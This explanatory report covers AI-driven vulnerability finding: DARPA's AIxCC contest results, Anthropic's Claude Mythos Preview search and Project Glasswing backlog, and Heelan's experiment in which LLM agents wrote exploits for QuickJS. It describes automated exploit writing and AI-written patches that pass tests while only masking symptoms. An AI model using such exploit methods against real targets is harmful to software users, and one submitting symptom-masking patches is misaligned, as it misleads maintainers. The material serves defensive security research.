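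Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. The scored round began in late June 2025, and DARPA announced the results that August. The most thorough account is *SoK* by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who studied the code of all seven systems and the organizers' records. These researchers had excellent access but also a stake in the contest, since many belong to Team Atlanta, which won, and others worked for rival finalists or for the company that ran the contest.

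### The tasks and the scoring

The systems worked on their own for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The 48 scored tasks came from 24 projects, ranging from a photo-metadata library of 16,000 lines to Wireshark, a network analyzer of 4.9 million lines. The organizers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. Most were new flaws modeled on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. In 32 tasks, the system received a code change and had to find what the change had broken, much as Big Sleep did with SQLite. The other 16 tasks each covered a whole codebase.

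A system could score in four ways:

- A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points.
- A patch earned up to 6.
- Assessing a bug report earned up to 1. The organizers sent out reports in the format used by static analyzers, which read code without running it. Some reports were false, and the system had to decide which.
- A bundle earned up to 7 for correctly linking a proof, a patch and a report that concerned the same flaw. A wrong link cost points.

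Proofs, patches and assessments lost value as time passed, down to half at the deadline.

Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a vulnerability counted only if some input to a harness could trigger a crash, so the organizers could check every proof by running it. Some logic flaws also qualified, because sanitizers can crash a program when it breaks a rule written into their code. Memory errors are rare in Java, for example, but the sanitizers in the Java fuzzer Jazzer can stop a program when outside input makes it run a system command.

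Wrong submissions reduced a team's score on the task in question. If r is the share of a team's submissions on a task that were right, the organizers multiplied its points by

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its points. At 50% it lost 6%, and at 40% it lost 13%. This penalty is mild compared with the burden on a volunteer maintainer, who would lose far more than 6% of a working day if half of all incoming reports were wrong. Extra proofs of the same flaw did not reduce a team's accuracy, but only the last one scored, and later proofs were worth less. Every team therefore tried to filter out duplicates and submitted each new proof immediately.

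### Three ways to combine fuzzers with language models

All seven systems ran fuzzers in parallel and used language models, but they divided the work differently, and the top three finishers show the range of approaches.

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, ran as many methods as possible side by side. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes several fuzzers working alongside language model agents and symbolic execution, a technique that treats a program's branches as equations and solves for an input that makes the program take a chosen path. The models wrote test inputs, scripts that generate inputs, and descriptions of the file formats that a harness expects. The fuzzers used all of this and kept only the inputs that reached new code, so a bad guess from a model wasted only a little computing time.

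Buttercup, from the security company Trail of Bits, used language models more sparingly. Its designers broke each task into fixed steps and called a model only where conventional tools were not enough, such as for writing an input to reach a function the fuzzers had not entered. They avoided expensive reasoning models because they believed cheaper models could handle small, well-defined problems.

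Theori's RoboDuck gave the models the most freedom. It collected suspected bugs from a static analyzer and from models reading the code, then ranked them using the probability a model assigned to its own verdict. For each promising candidate, one agent looked for an input that reached the suspicious line and another tried to make that line fail. RoboDuck passed the results, including failed attempts, to its fuzzers, in case a small mutation would trigger the crash. Even a quite unreliable ranking would not invalidate the proofs, because a suspected bug still had to crash the program.

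Atlantis checked crashes particularly carefully before submitting them. It re-ran each crashing input in an environment identical to the organizers', and removed duplicates by comparing stack traces (the chain of function calls leading to the failure). When the task concerned a code change, it also ran the input on the old version, which must not crash if the change caused the failure. In the incomplete surviving logs, Kim and colleagues count 1,003 candidate proofs, of which 118 passed verification. Many of the 118 were duplicates, and the organizers credited Atlantis with 43.

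### Results and costs

The scores, submission counts and spending in the table come from Zhang and colleagues. The counts of correct submissions are calculated from their reported accuracy percentages and exclude duplicates.

| Team | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Total spending | Of which on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 | $29,400 |
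| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 | $11,500 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 | $600 |

The scores don't reliably show how well each system could find bugs, because much of the gap came from systems breaking down. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk once built, which probably crippled both Buttercup and RoboDuck partway through. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug proved nearly as many flaws as the winner but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. Even Atlantis failed silently on every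 task from one Java project. The accuracy penalty decided second place, because Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits until it lost 16 points for wrong submissions.

Different reports give different success rates for the same result. At the prize ceremony, Carney reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the systems had together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The organizers then recounted and concluded that they had planted only 63, so DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives rates of 86% and 68% for the same 54 found and 43 patched. DARPA's announcement describes 68% as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified", but it is the share of all planted flaws, and 43 is 80% of the 54 found. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%.

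A flaw counts toward the 86% if any of the seven systems found it, and no single system came close to that share. Atlantis has 43 correct proofs, some of which may be for flaws that nobody planted.

Unplanted flaws in the real code earned points too. DARPA counted 18 of them in August 2025, 6 in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues, working later from the full records, count 25 across ten projects, with patches for 12. Their count of real flaws is seven higher than DARPA's and their count of planted flaws is seven lower, but both sources give 54 as the number of planted flaws found. If the organizers had moved seven discovered flaws from one group to the other, that number should have fallen too. Neither source explains the difference.

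DARPA publicized an average cost of about $152, which Carney defines as the cost per successful proof, patch, report assessment or bundle, so it is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each would pay for about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply only about 430 correct submissions once duplicates are removed, or roughly $835 each. DARPA probably counted duplicates as successes, and Lacrosse alone produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

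Spending per distinct flaw is more useful for the cost formula given earlier. Dividing each team's total spending, including patching, by its number of correct proofs gives between $940 and $2,700 for every team except Lacrosse. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes an automatic system that validated 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities that would each let an ordinary user gain greater control of the machine, and drafted patches for them. The model use cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. This is similar to the teams' figures, but these were real flaws in the core of an operating system that people have examined for decades.

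### What fuzzing could find alone

When a system combines fuzzers with language models, either may explain its success. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the planted flaws, with no language model. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours, repeated this three times, and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it. The test favored fuzzing in one respect, because they ran it only on harnesses that led to a planted flaw, whereas the competing systems had to identify the relevant harnesses while also doing other tasks.

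| | Planted | Found by fuzzing alone | Found only by the competing systems | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Fuzzing alone found more than half of the flaws, and three quarters of those in C. The organizers had made many of the C flaws easy to trigger so that those tasks would test patching and the sorting of duplicates. Fuzzing did much worse on Java. Java programs tend to expect highly structured input such as XML, and the example files that the fuzzers started from were of lower quality. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

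The 22 flaws in the third column are the best evidence that the language models helped. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of them. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain had added little to basic fuzzing except language models, so the models probably account for most of these finds. However, nobody has re-run the systems without the models, and longer fuzzing or better starting files might have found some of the 22.

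The models helped most when a task came with a code change, because a model could read the change and write an input aimed at it. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in such tasks. Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug also had conventional tools for steering a fuzzer toward a chosen piece of code, but these tools added no finds in those tasks.

The other obstacles were mostly conditions that an input must satisfy before the flawed code runs. One flaw required a PDF with a particular kind of embedded form, and another required a properly built spreadsheet. In other cases, the program first decompressed the input, decoded it as a web address, or checked that it matched a text pattern. As with checksums, random changes rarely satisfy such conditions, and coverage gives a fuzzer little help because an input that is almost right follows the same path as one that is completely wrong. Most of the systems had their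 models write a short script to build the input instead of writing the raw bytes directly.

Scripts were not always enough. Nobody found two flaws in curl, a tool for transferring data, that could be reached only through several cryptographic steps. One required encrypting data with the AES cipher and then encoding the result as text. Zhang and colleagues think that the models' errors accumulated from step to step, and that tools to verify the intermediate results could have helped. The skeptical argument predicts that errors will compound in this way, and here the only check came at the end.

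Language models can also help find flaws at low cost. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied on conventional fuzzing and used language models mainly to write starting inputs. It spent $1,100 on the models and proved 41 flaws, at least seven of which fuzzing alone had not found.

### Valid crashes that the systems lost

The competing systems also missed some flaws that plain fuzzing could find. Several of these losses happened in the checks and the surrounding software, after the hard part was done or nearly done. The checkers were incomplete in the sense used earlier, meaning that they rejected correct answers.

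One flaw planted in the video decoder dav1d was a sum too large for its number type. Unlike AddressSanitizer, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks for this error. Several teams had included that tool, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly.

Another bug, in the Linux system manager systemd, crashed the program only when the same input ran a second time. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems tested theirs only once, got no crash, and discarded a valid proof.

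Sorting out duplicates also caused losses. The organizers had planted five buffer overflows in one function of shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship. The crash reports for these overflows differed only by line number, so systems that grouped crashes by function treated the five as one. Hangs were even harder to tell apart, because a program that never finishes leaves almost the same trace whatever the cause. In the PDF library PDFBox, one easily triggered hang kept recurring and stopped the fuzzers from reaching the flaws behind it. A person would patch the first hang temporarily and carry on, but none of the systems tried that.

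A better language model would not have fixed most of these problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system reliably running their baseline fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

### Why a fix is harder to check than a crash

A proof of vulnerability and a patch make different kinds of claim:

- Proof: there is an input that makes this program fail.
- Patch: no input makes the repaired program fail in this way, and every legitimate input still gets the result it should.

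A proof of vulnerability needs only one input that triggers the bug. Tests can show that a patch fails, but they can't prove that it works, because they cover only a few of the possible inputs. This favors attackers, who need only a result that a single run can confirm.

The organizers made their patch test as strict as they reasonably could. A patch had to build, pass the project's functional tests, and stop every crashing input that any team or the organizers had found for that flaw. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that pooling the inputs rewarded patches that removed the cause over those that filtered out one known input. After the round, people reviewed the patches for problems such as one described in DARPA's rules. If a program crashes because it frees the same memory twice, deleting every instruction that frees memory stops every crashing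 input, but the program then holds on to all the memory it uses.

To measure how many bad patches pass automatic tests, Zhang and colleagues gave two simple agents the crashing inputs for all 63 flaws. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a small patching agent taken from Atlantis. Two experts reviewed the patches that passed every automatic test and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%).

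Some rejected patches stopped the symptom without fixing its cause. For an infinite loop, an agent would cap the number of repetitions and leave the mistake that kept the loop going. Others blocked one way of triggering the flaw but not another. Some changed what the program did. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors along edges, and no functional test checked for this. A few introduced new bugs, such as a memory leak.

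Running the language models cost about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval, while the human review of the patches took a person-week for each system. Confirming that a crash happened requires no such review, but for patches the reading and sorting described earlier becomes the main expense.

Patches were correct more often when the teams' checks were stricter. Atlanta's were correct 84% of the time and Trail of Bits' 79%. All 11 of Shellphish's were correct, but its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting and may have held back doubtful patches. Theori (32%) and Fuzzing Brain (23%) did much worse, mainly because they submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two tasks, so their figures reflect submission strategy as well as patch quality. Of 99 bundles, 8 were wrong, 7 of them because the patch did not work.

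These measurements used models from 2025, but newer models have the same difficulty. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious real vulnerabilities in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. Few of the patches closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behavior, and some passed the tests without fixing the cause. The researchers chose complex flaws, so the results are weak evidence about routine repairs.

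### When no crash confirms a report

The report-assessment task tested the reverse problem, deciding whether a given report is true. The organizers sent out 13 reports, 8 true and 5 false, with no crashing input attached. Finding a crash that matches a report is good evidence that the report is true, but failing to find one does not show that it is false.

Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain accepted this limit. Atlanta and Trail of Bits endorsed a report only when they had a matching crash and otherwise gave no answer. Fuzzing Brain also let a language model endorse reports, but never reject them. So none of the three could score on the five false reports. Trail of Bits answered only once, correctly. Atlanta answered eight times and was wrong twice, because it had matched real crashes to false reports whose claims they did not support.

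Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug let a language model judge every report, and got 9 and 10 of the 13 right, respectively. A system that called every report true would have got 8 right. With so few reports, these results are only weak evidence that the models could recognize a false one.

### From planted flaws to real ones

The finalists had to release their systems as open-source software, but others could not easily run them because the teams had built them around the competition's cloud setup and large budgets. *OSS-CRS* (2026) presents a framework that removes some of these obstacles. Its developers moved the winning system into the framework and used it to find 10 previously unknown bugs in 8 open-source projects.

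DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time this program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis, and DARPA had paid out $830,000. Nobody planted these flaws, so the share of the projects' flaws that the systems found is unknown. The teams had to adapt their software to handle a wider range of inputs and to write reports that people could read, which the competition had not required.

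The companies that run critical infrastructure, which DARPA most wanted to help, have been slower to adopt the teams' systems. Some told the teams that their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but could not get permission. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them.

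## Claude Mythos Preview and the search for unknown memory flaws

The AIxCC finalists combined their language models with fuzzers, static analyzers and scheduling software, and much of that software broke. Anthropic used far less supporting software in its search for zero-days in early 2026. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected organizations because it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe what they found with the model in about a month. They looked for unknown flaws partly because most of their benchmarks had become too easy for the model, and partly because it could not have memorized a flaw that nobody had published.

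### The search procedure

The team used the same routine for each project:

1. The researchers start a container, a sealed environment with no connection to the internet or to other machines, which holds the program and its source code.
2. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5.
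3. Many copies of the model start work in parallel, beginning with the most promising files. Each copy concentrates on one file and receives a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability.
4. The agent reads the code, guesses at a flaw and runs the program to confirm or reject the guess, adding debugging code where that helps. It ends by reporting that it found nothing or by submitting a bug report with a proof of vulnerability and instructions for reproducing it.
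5. A final agent reads each bug report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting. This weeds out bugs that are valid but affect almost nobody.

In 2024, Naptime also tested each guess by running the program, but with much weaker models. Giving each agent its own file makes hundreds of copies less likely to find the same bug.

The file ratings and the final judgment depend only on the model's opinion. If the model rates a flawed file too low, the search reaches that file late or never, and a wrong final judgment may throw out a good report. As with RoboDuck's ranking of suspected bugs, these mistakes waste money and miss flaws but don't produce false crashes.

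### AddressSanitizer as the judge

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors. Critical software is largely written in C and C++, and their team knows memory corruption well. Years of auditing have removed the easy memory bugs, so finding the remaining ones is a good test of a model. Memory errors are also easy to verify. Tools like AddressSanitizer, they write, "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They had reported 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to Mozilla, which develops Firefox, and all were real. They had not yet found a false positive when using Mythos Preview on FFmpeg.

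"Perfectly" is nearly the right word for the accuracy of AddressSanitizer's reports that a program made a forbidden memory access, given how the tool is designed. If even 3% of such reports were wrong, 112 in a row would all be correct only about 3% of the time.

A real bug is not necessarily a security problem. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) count 22 vulnerabilities from two weeks of work on Firefox with Opus 4.6, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The 112 reports seem to come from the same collaboration. If so, all of them described real bugs but only about a fifth described vulnerabilities, close to the quarter that Google found among OSS-Fuzz's early bugs.

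Mythos Preview found a real flaw that poses little danger in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a very common video format. H.264 divides each frame into slices, and the decoder keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. The slice counter can go higher than the largest number the table can store, and that largest number also serves as the marker for "no slice". If a frame has an abnormally large number of slices, one slice's number matches the marker. The decoder then treats a nonexistent block as a real neighbor and writes outside its allocated memory.

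The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Fuzzers had tested FFmpeg heavily since then without finding it. Code coverage probably did little to guide them to it, as with the first SQLite flaw Big Sleep found, because a frame with a thousand slices runs much the same code as a frame with ten.

AddressSanitizer confirms that the forbidden write happens. But Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because an attacker could write only a few bytes this way, and they think it would be hard to build a working exploit from that.

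The worst flaw they found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, also only causes a crash. It had been in the code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, for 27 years. It matters more than the FFmpeg flaw because a stranger could use it to crash a machine remotely and repeatedly, which might take down a company's network. A checker reports much the same crash in both cases, so judging the danger requires knowing what the program is for and who can reach it.

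### Why the $50 discovery cost more than $50

The search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the TCP flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say that figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The average run cost less than $20. A budget of $50 would have covered two or three average runs, which would almost certainly have missed this flaw. If one run in 1,000 finds it, the expected cost under the formula given earlier is $20 divided by 0.001, or $20,000. This is a rough guess because the rate is estimated from a single success, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

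The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means 40, the average is about $500 per finding, so an attacker who would settle for any usable flaw pays less than one looking for a particular flaw. The AIxCC teams spent between $940 and $2,700 per proven flaw, but their spending included patching, and Carlini and colleagues don't give the severity of the other OpenBSD findings.

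The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. It turned up several important vulnerabilities besides the H.264 flaw, and FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of them by April. That figure does not appear to include the wages of the people who reviewed the findings, whose time turned out to be the scarcer resource.

### From a crash to control

Anthropic also runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into the code, and Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale. The scale goes from a basic crash at step 1 to a complete control-flow hijack at step 5, in which the attacker decides what the program executes next.

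Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached step 1 between 150 and 175 times, step 2 about 100 times and step 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at steps 1 and 2, a handful at steps 3 and 4, and ten at step 5. All ten targets were fully patched, so OSS-Fuzz's continuous fuzzing had not removed the flaws.

The ten hijacks amount to one for every 700 entry points, and fewer than 2% of the model's crashes ended in a hijack. A crash was therefore still weak evidence that an attacker could take over the program. However, the model had only one run per entry point, and the earlier models had achieved no hijacks. The improvement was also large in a separate test of writing Firefox exploits, where Opus 4.6 had almost always failed.

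### What remained for people

No automatic tool can check a severity rating the way AddressSanitizer checks a memory access. Anthropic hired outside security experts to reproduce the model's most serious findings and rate their severity before any report went to a maintainer. In the first 198 reports, the experts' rating matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and was within one level 98% of the time.

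Mythos Preview did less well on a larger sample in May. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The model therefore overrated at least 31% of the real flaws and matched the reviewers' exact rating on at most 69%. The two samples may have differed in more than size, since nothing indicates that the April reports were all rated high or critical. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) cites another tally with a wider gap, in which Claude models rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

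After reviewers confirmed a flaw, someone had to check whether a fix already existed, write a detailed report and design a patch. Patching a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Carlini and colleagues noted in April that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found by then.

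### Results that outsiders could not inspect

Because Anthropic would not publish unpatched flaws, outsiders initially had to judge the model by a few examples. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the blog Schneier on Security, compares these to a "highlight reel". In June 2026, the blog's author, Bruce Schneier, complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that hardly any of the flaws had been fixed and that the company was asking people to trust it.

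Anthropic responded by publishing a cryptographic hash of each finding. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, and nobody can feasibly write a different document with the same fingerprint. When Anthropic later releases the full description of a flaw, anyone can check whether its hash matches the one published earlier. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies what the hashed document contains, including the reproduction steps and a separate fingerprint of the proof of vulnerability.

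A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the description by a certain date and has not altered it since. Other people can test whether the description is correct only after the release, when they have the reproduction steps. Carlini and colleagues promised to release details within 135 days of reporting a flaw, but in November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious reports were still secret after the 90-day disclosure deadline.

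### False alarms outside memory errors

The critics also wanted to know how often the model raised false alarms before anyone filtered its output. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls the agreement on 198 reports impressive but incomplete. It mentions research in which similar models detected nearly every real bug but also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in code that developers had already fixed.

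On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that by November 2, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%. The other 367 were wrong, so the search as a whole has no perfect check. Besides memory errors, the public entries include ways to bypass a login or insert commands into a database query, which AddressSanitizer cannot confirm. This limitation probably accounts for many of the 367, but the 94.2% is not broken down by type of flaw.

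The rate also can't be applied to the 31,590 candidates that the firms had not reviewed, because Anthropic sends critical and high-severity findings for review first, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. A "valid" finding is a real bug, but it may be one that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker can normally reach the code.

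Curl's maintainers had a much worse experience than 94.2% would suggest. Cornelißen recounts that in May, hours of checking left Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, with one low-severity vulnerability out of five findings that had arrived marked as confirmed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Stenberg had received 45 more reports by November. Of the 34 he had reviewed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity and nine were still undecided.

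One project isn't enough to establish the overall rate, and some of the 19 may have been real bugs without being security flaws. New flaws are also unusually hard to find in curl. Stenberg notes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that it had been through years of fuzzing and scans by several other AI tools before Mythos Preview. When few real flaws remain, any check that lets some false reports through should, by the precision formula, produce a larger share of them.

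### Was the model better than existing tools?

Schneier said the common belief that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models is "just not true." Anthropic itself says many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws went unnoticed for years, so past testing was not enough to find them, but we can't infer from their age what a fuzzer with a good harness and a $10,000 budget would have found. A fuzzing-only baseline like the one Zhang and colleagues ran for AIxCC, run on the same versions of FFmpeg, would be better evidence.

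Anthropic's reply relies on its partners' experience. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories. It called the model a real step forward, but thought it was hard to compare cleanly with earlier models because it works differently. The partners also knew they were testing a much-publicized model, so they may have searched harder. Epoch AI, a research group, compared scores on about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found a major advance in writing exploits, which is a separate skill from finding flaws.

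### Project Glasswing's backlog

The partners belong to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) launched alongside the model so that defenders could fix important software before attackers had anything comparable. The first members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By late May, about 50 organizations had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations would join.

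Anthropic separately searches open-source projects and reports the vulnerabilities it finds to their maintainers. The May counts of reports and patches below come from dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
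| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. There is also a backlog in reporting flaws to maintainers. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says it has many confirmed bugs that it has not had the capacity to report.

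Anthropic bypasses its own reviewers for a growing number of findings and sends them straight to maintainers, often at the maintainers' request. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 were sent this way and, according to the dashboard, may contain false positives. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the free scans that the company also began offering in October to projects that sign up. Maintainers who sign up sort the findings themselves. This speeds up reporting, but it leaves volunteers with the work of reading each report, which the expert reviewers were meant to spare them.

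The harshest assessment comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyzes the ledger, Anthropic's public list of hashes. Garrity found only 217 flaws marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. According to Poireault's account of the same analysis, the ledger's 7,349 entries break down as follows:

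| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Poireault describes the first three groups as validated flaws, but many of them went to maintainers without any outside review.

The figure of 217 is too low as a count of repairs. The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen identifies the 217 as the part of that total marked "fixed" in the ledger. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and repair in their own products. Even so, 629 patches for 5,087 reports is a poor ratio, and Garrity's complaint about the burden on maintainers is valid with either number.

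Anthropic defines a "duplicate" in the ledger as a bug that its own models found twice. Garrity also reads the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but the definition doesn't support that reading. Anthropic reported many of these duplicates before noticing them, and it lowered several of its published totals in November as a result. Giving each agent a separate file evidently did not prevent repeats, perhaps because one bug can show up in several files.

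Garrity also reports that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published CVEs credited to Anthropic. This is some evidence against the more alarming predictions, but defenders learned of these flaws first, and most of the unpatched ones are still secret. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found a larger effect across the industry. Notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos Preview. The timing is consistent with an effect from Project Glasswing, but other AI tools were also improving in those months.

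Anthropic's November totals include discoveries by later Mythos models and other Claude models. The best language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its program for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access. Other companies can now run similar searches. OpenAI, for example, has found 948 validated flaws in the Linux kernel.

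As more models can find the same flaws, a flaw is less likely to stay secret until it is patched. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that independent rediscovery is already becoming more common. For flaws reported from January 2027, the company will therefore shorten its 90-day wait before publishing to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. It expects AI-written patches to help maintainers keep up, and will include one with its reports where possible. But the AIxCC results showed that a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong, so maintainers will have to review these patches too.

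## Writing exploits under automatic tests

Project Glasswing's reviewers had to judge how dangerous each flaw was, because a sanitizer reports only that a program broke a memory rule. A working exploit demonstrates part of that danger, which leaves reviewers less to judge. An exploit is much harder to write than an input that causes a crash, but a machine can check it almost as easily.

### The QuickJS experiment

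In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan described giving this job to agents built on the language models Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.2, from OpenAI. The target was QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the language of web pages. Another of Heelan's agents had found the flaw, a zero-day, so neither model could have memorized an exploit for it.

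Heelan varied the defenses and the goal, such as opening a shell or writing a file. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved all but two.

Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, the word fragments by which companies measure and bill a model's work. With Opus 4.5, a run that used the whole allowance cost about $30. Most challenges took less than an hour. In the hardest, the agent had to write specified text to a specified file, even though Heelan had removed every function QuickJS uses to access files or the operating system and had turned on several modern defenses. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours with 50 million tokens, which cost about $50. Heelan was running four agents at once, so he puts the true cost nearer $150. As with Anthropic's OpenBSD search, the cost of the successful run excludes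 the failed ones.

The test checks for an effect that the program could not normally produce. In the shell scenarios, Heelan's test program listened for a network connection, ran QuickJS on the agent's file, and sent a command that would open a connection if a shell received it. QuickJS could not normally open connections or start other programs, so a connection meant the exploit had worked.

The test program can check an exploit without analyzing how it works, so it checks new methods the same way as known ones. Its false-acceptance rate is close to zero as long as the agent cannot tamper with the program.

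### Two conditions for buying exploits with computing

Heelan expects parts of hacking to become "industrialised". By this he means that the number of tokens an organization can pay for will limit its output, and the number of hackers it employs will matter much less. A task has to meet two conditions:

- An agent can search for solutions without human help. It needs an environment to experiment in, suitable tools, and enough competence to learn from one attempt what to try next.
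- The agent can check its solutions with a test that is accurate and fast and involves no human.

Writing exploits has both properties. A third property, whether the agent can finish its search offline before touching the real target, matters mainly for intrusions into live networks.

The second condition keeps f near zero in the formulas given earlier. The first requires p to be above zero and to increase with effort. If a model keeps repeating the same bad idea, giving it more attempts will not lead it to a better one.

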